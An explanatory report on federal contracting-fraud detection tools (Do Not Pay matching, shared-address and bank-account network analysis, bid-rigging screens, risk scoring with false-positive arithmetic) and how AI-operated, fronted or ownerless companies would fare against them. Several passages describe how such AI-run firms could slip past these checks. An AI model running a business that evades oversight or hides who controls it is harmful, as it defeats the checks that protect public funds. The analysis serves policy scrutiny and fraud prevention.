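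The examples are also older than the task force. In one, the defense contractor Sierra Nevada agreed to pay $7.75 million over its hiring of a consultant who still worked for the Pentagon's Joint Staff and helped it win three contracts. The consultant had formed a business with another Sierra Nevada employee, then took that person's name off it to hide the connection.

In the other case, Broadway Electric and its subsidiary Cornerstone Contracting used qualifying small firms to win set-aside contracts, including some reserved for disabled veterans. They did most of the work themselves and paid the small firms a fee of 1 to 3 percent. Two whistleblowers will share $3.7 million of the $21.3 million settlement, which suggests that the case began with people who knew about the scheme rather than with a search of contract data.

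GSA made a second claim a month later, which *GSA claims it found $1.2B in suspected COVID-related contracting fraud* (Robles, 2026) reported on September 24. *GSA seeks tech to combat government contracting fraud* (Will, 2026) reports that the $1.2 billion relates to only five contracts and describes the $13 billion as suspected fraud in other contracts. But GSA's August review also covered pandemic spending, so the two figures could overlap.

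The White House has put GSA's estimates on its Fraud Ledger, a public website of fraud that the task force says it has found (Robles, 2026, *GSA says it’s uncovered ‘record-setting’ $13B in suspected procurement fraud*). GovIntegrity (2026), in *The White House’s New Fraud Ledger Doesn’t Add Up*, tried to reproduce the ledger's SBA entries and could not. The ledger credits the SBA with $22.6 billion in "fraud enforced", which it defines as money recovered. Nearly all of that appears to be a single package of 562,000 pandemic loans that the SBA sent to the Treasury for collection. Political Wire's *White House Claim of $250 Billion in Fraud Questionable* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that some of the task force's numbers are overstated and rely on temporary funding pauses and older cases.

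The $13 billion figure doesn't show how well GSA's tools find fraud, because nobody outside the agency knows how many of the suspicions have been confirmed. The figure may still be correct, and GSA may have good evidence that it can't publish while investigators are working.

### Flags, suspicions and proven cases

A flag is a software result, such as a match between two records or a high risk score. It becomes a suspicion when a person reviews the evidence and thinks fraud may have happened. Fraud is proved later, if at all, by a conviction, a court judgment or an admission. A settlement may include none of these. Broadway, Cornerstone and two executives accepted responsibility for their conduct, but Sierra Nevada settled without a finding of liability.

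Fraud depends on somebody's state of mind. In a November 2026 request for information, GSA said it wants to detect "reckless or intentional misrepresentation to gain an advantage in federal contracting", according to Will. A missing tax record or a shared address can't show that anybody was reckless. Matt Batzel, the GSA official in charge of the work, accepts that the technology only finds risks for people to review.

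GAO's *Federal Data* (2026) compared federal awards with the government's exclusion records and found 2,074 awards to recipients who were listed as excluded at the time. GAO warned that the matches alone did not show that any award was improper, and that each would need its own review. An agency may, for example, let an excluded firm finish existing work.

The value of flagged contracts is also a poor measure of fraud. In April 2026 the task force and GSA began writing to nearly 400 businesses that held almost $6.3 billion in contracts. Ward and Koch (2026) report in *JD Vance's task force flags nearly $6.3B in government contracts* that the businesses had 30 days to prove that they were legitimate and had a physical address. If a business with a $50 million contract had simply moved offices and forgotten to update its record, the total would still include the full $50 million.

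### Matching names against Do Not Pay

The simplest tools compare one list with another. Treasury's Do Not Pay service lets agencies do this before making an award or a payment. According to GAO, the service's lists include SAM.gov's records of debarred contractors, Treasury's records of people who owe child support or debts to the government, and Social Security's death records.

Do Not Pay looks for exact matches on details such as a taxpayer number, entity ID, legal name or bank account, according to *Do Not Pay Federal Payment Verification Runs Four Times*, a guide for grant recipients by the vendor OpenGrants. The agency decides how to respond to a match, so a match does not automatically stop a payment. OpenGrants thinks an outdated name or a closed bank account is more likely to cause problems for honest recipients than actual ineligibility.

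Some of the best-measured results come from checking death records. The Cato Institute (2026), a think tank that favors smaller government, cites a GAO finding on a three-year pilot that gave Do Not Pay access to Social Security's death data. In its first year, the pilot identified or prevented $113.5 million in improper payments at a cost of $4.6 million. An improper payment is any payment the government should not have made or made in the wrong amount, so the figure includes honest mistakes.

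A death is also much easier to establish than a fraud. In one of GAO's cases of hidden ownership, a contractor kept naming a disabled veteran as majority owner after the veteran died. The agency could have discovered this quickly by checking death records, but only if it had searched for the owner as well as the company.

Gaps in the data limit this kind of matching. GAO found that agencies can use more than 100 federal data sources to check eligibility, and Do Not Pay accounted for 28 of them. Most exclusion records have no entity ID because the system does not always require one. Software therefore has to rely on names and addresses, which people spell in different ways. The Privacy Act of 1974 also restricts what agencies can tell each other about individuals. The Congressional Research Service's *Centralizing Access to Data to Prevent Improper Payments* explains that an executive order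 of March 2025 told agencies to complete the paperwork needed to share names and Social Security numbers with the Treasury.

Do Not Pay would probably clear all three kinds of AI-run bidder. The Ohio woman who owns the captioning firm is alive and has no exclusion, and the same may be true of the Nevada man who rents out his name. An ownerless company has no owner to look up. The contracting site SamSearch reports that Treasury is adding data on whether a business is still registered, which could flag a company that a state has dissolved. But an LLC that dissolved because its last member had left 90 days earlier might still be listed as active, since nobody would have told the state.

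### Shared addresses, bank accounts and officers

Network analysis looks for links between companies that appear separate. The software treats each company, address, phone number, bank account and officer as a point, and draws a line between any two found in the same record. Two bidders linked to the same bank account are two steps apart, even if they have different names and owners. An analyst can search for every bidder within two steps of an excluded firm, or for groups of bidders that share several points.

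Some shared details are much stronger evidence of a connection between companies than others. Thousands of unrelated companies can share a registered agent's address, and dozens can share an accountant's phone number. Unrelated companies are far less likely to be paid into the same bank account. GAO used shared details to find apparently connected bidders in defense competitions.

GSA has recently been contacting companies that list a virtual office in SAM.gov. *No Place Like Home*, an article by government contracts lawyer Graves, explains that each company needs its own physical address to get the CAGE code required for registration. The rules exclude mailbox rentals and most virtual offices, but officials have not always enforced them. Strict enforcement would probably have stopped GAO's fictitious HUBZone firms that listed rented mailboxes or a virtual office as their addresses.

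It would do less against AI-run companies. According to Graves, both the rules and GSA's help desk suggest that a company without suitable premises use the home address of an officer or board member. The Ohio woman could give her own address, and the man in Nevada could truthfully give his. An ownerless company would have more trouble because it has no officer whose home address it could use. Graves also expects the enforcement to catch innocent companies.

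Network analysis is most promising where one person runs several companies through fronts. That person could hire a different front for each company, but would probably want the money to end up in one place. GSA has a record of the account that receives each company's federal payments, but transfers out of that account appear only in bank records, which investigators can normally get only after opening a case. The analysis also works only if someone has recorded the link, and Sierra Nevada's consultant defeated it, at least for a time, by removing one name.

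### Bids that look coordinated

Companies that secretly agree who will win a contract often leave traces in their prices. The intended winner bids, and the others submit higher "cover" bids to create the appearance of competition. Suppose that four firms compete for a captioning contract in each of two invented competitions:

| | Lowest bid | Second | Third | Highest | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
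| Competition A | $170,000 | $195,000 | $230,000 | $265,000 | 19% |
| Competition B | $200,000 | $215,000 | $216,000 | $217,000 | 4% |

The coefficient of variation measures how spread out the bids are by dividing their standard deviation by their average. The bids in B are much closer together than those in A. The three losing bids in B are within $2,000 of each other, while the winner is $15,000 below them all. This could happen if the winner had told the others what to bid, or if three honest firms had similar costs and the fourth had found a cheaper way to work.

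In *Machine Learning with Statistical Screens for Detecting Bid-Rigging Cartels* (2019), Huber and Imhof trained models on measures like these from Swiss construction tenders. The models correctly classified more than 80 percent of the tenders as collusive or competitive. However, collusion was far more common in the sample than it probably is among all public tenders, and accuracy differed between collusive and competitive tenders.

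US agencies would find the method hard to apply widely. The main federal contract database records how many firms bid but not who lost or what they offered, so analysts would have to collect losing bids from individual contract files. A small purchase like the captioning job might attract only two or three quotations, too few for meaningful statistics.

AI would also make similar bids weaker evidence of collusion. If several captioning firms ask the same model to estimate costs and set a price, their bids could have similar prices, and even the same phrases and mistakes, without any agreement between the firms. An investigator would need other evidence, such as messages between the firms or signs that one person instructed all of their agents.

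### Why most flags would be wrong

A trained model combines many signals into one score. Its developers give it facts about past contractors, such as their age, address, staff and prices, along with investigators' labels of each one as fraudulent or honest. The model identifies which combinations of facts were most common among the fraudulent contractors and uses them to score new bidders. The agency then reviews every bidder that scores above a threshold it has chosen. A lower threshold catches more frauds but also flags more honest firms.

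Even an accurate model will produce mostly false flags if fraud is rare. In a hypothetical group of 100,000 bidders that includes 100 sham companies, a test that catches 80 percent of the shams and wrongly flags 2 percent of the honest firms would flag 80 shams and 1,998 honest firms.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sham companies | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Honest companies | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
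| Total | 2,078 | 97,922 | 100,000 |

Only 80 of the 2,078 flags, about 4 percent, are right. If each review took ten hours, the agency would need about ten full-time staff for a year and would spend 260 hours for every sham firm it found. For half of the flags to be right, the share of honest firms that the test wrongly flags would have to fall from 2 percent to about 0.08 percent.

The test is still useful. In the example, a flagged bidder has about a 1 in 26 chance of being a sham, compared with 1 in 1,000 for a random bidder. That is enough to justify phoning the company, but far from enough to justify suspending it.

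A second test can make the flags more reliable. If the agency gave the 2,078 flagged firms another test that was equally accurate and independent of the first, 64 shams and about 40 honest firms would remain flagged, so about 62 percent of the final flags would be right. But 36 shams would escape instead of 20.

In practice, independent tests are hard to find. A firm that started last month will have no payroll history, no performance record and perhaps no office, so several tests may flag it simply because it is new. A test based on a different kind of evidence, such as an interview with the owner, would add more information than another search of the same records.

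No agency appears to have published the numbers needed to fill in such a table for federal contractors. The Pandemic Response Accountability Committee (PRAC), a group of inspectors general with its own data analysts, comes closer than GSA to showing results. PRAC reports helping with more than 1,200 investigations of over 24,000 subjects and about $2.5 billion in possible fraud losses. These figures show that investigators find the analysts' work useful, but not how many of the subjects had committed fraud or how many frauds the analysts missed.

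GSA could measure its own accuracy fairly cheaply by recording what reviewers decide about each flagged firm and then reviewing a random sample of firms that the software did not flag. This is a good time to ask for such measurements because GSA is still looking for products. Companies have until December 10, 2026, to respond to its request for information, and a purchase may follow.

### What an AI-run company would trigger

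AI-run companies would set off several common warning signs, but so would many honest small firms.

| Signal | AI-operated company | Fronted company | Honest firms that also trigger it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payroll | Often | Often | Owners who work alone or use subcontractors |
| New, with no contract record | At first | Often | Every new firm |
| Home or virtual office | Often | Often | Consultants who work from home |
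| Address, officer or bank account shared with another bidder | Sometimes | Likely if one person runs several | Sister companies |
| Prices or wording close to a rival's | If they use the same model | If they use the same model | Firms with the same bidding software |
| Late work or complaints | Only if the agents do badly | Only if the agents do badly | Firms in difficulty |

An ownerless company would look much like the fronted one, with the added problem that its records would name either someone who had left or no one currently involved.

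A recent search for contractors that break immigration rules shows how the payroll signal might work. GSA and the Department of Homeland Security compared contract data with records from E-Verify, the system employers use to confirm that people may work in the United States. They flagged 1,579 contractors holding more than $53 billion in contracts (Betz and Mizell, 2026, *Trump admin targets federal contractors with $53B in E-Verify crackdown*). According to the law firm Wiley's *E-Verify Enforcement* (2026), a contractor can receive a letter because it never enrolled in E-Verify, because it created no cases for the employees on a contract, or merely because its E-Verify profile doesn't match SAM.gov.

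The E-Verify rule generally covers contracts above $150,000 that last at least 120 days, so it could cover the one-year captioning contract unless an exception applied. If the Ohio woman had no employees, she would have no E-Verify cases to create, and software might flag this as a failure to check her workers. She would have 30 days to explain that she had no employees. This would be true, but an official unfamiliar with AI-operated companies might find it hard to believe.

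PRAC has treated a contractor's newness as a possible sign of fraud, working with the Treasury's tax inspector general to identify first-time contractors among companies that won pandemic contracts in 2020. PRAC cites one company that won more than $35 million in contracts and delivered none of the equipment, much as Bronze Star had failed to deliver tarps three years earlier. But an agency that treated every new firm as a likely fraud would exclude competitors it needs.

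Models trained on human fraud are also limited because their examples come from frauds that somebody has already caught. A model trained on cases exposed by faulty parts or whistleblowers, as some of GAO's were, would learn to associate fraud with bad work and disputes. If a fronted company delivered accurate captions on time for two years, its record would resemble those of the honest firms in the training data, and each good delivery could lower its fraud score.

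Poor labels would make this worse. If developers labeled every 8(a) firm that the SBA suspended over missing records as fraudulent, the software would learn to recognize companies that are slow with paperwork, and AI agents probably wouldn't be slow with it.

Software can also look for unusual companies without learning from past frauds. It might flag the captioning firm for earning $200,000 a year with no staff, or a single-owner company for bidding on 400 contracts in a month. This would find some AI-run companies but would not show whether they were AI-operated or fronted, since the two can have identical records. The agency would still have to call the owner and ask who controls the agents. If it also called a random sample of firms with good scores, it might find its first confirmed example of a fronted AI company, which developers would need to train a model to detect others.
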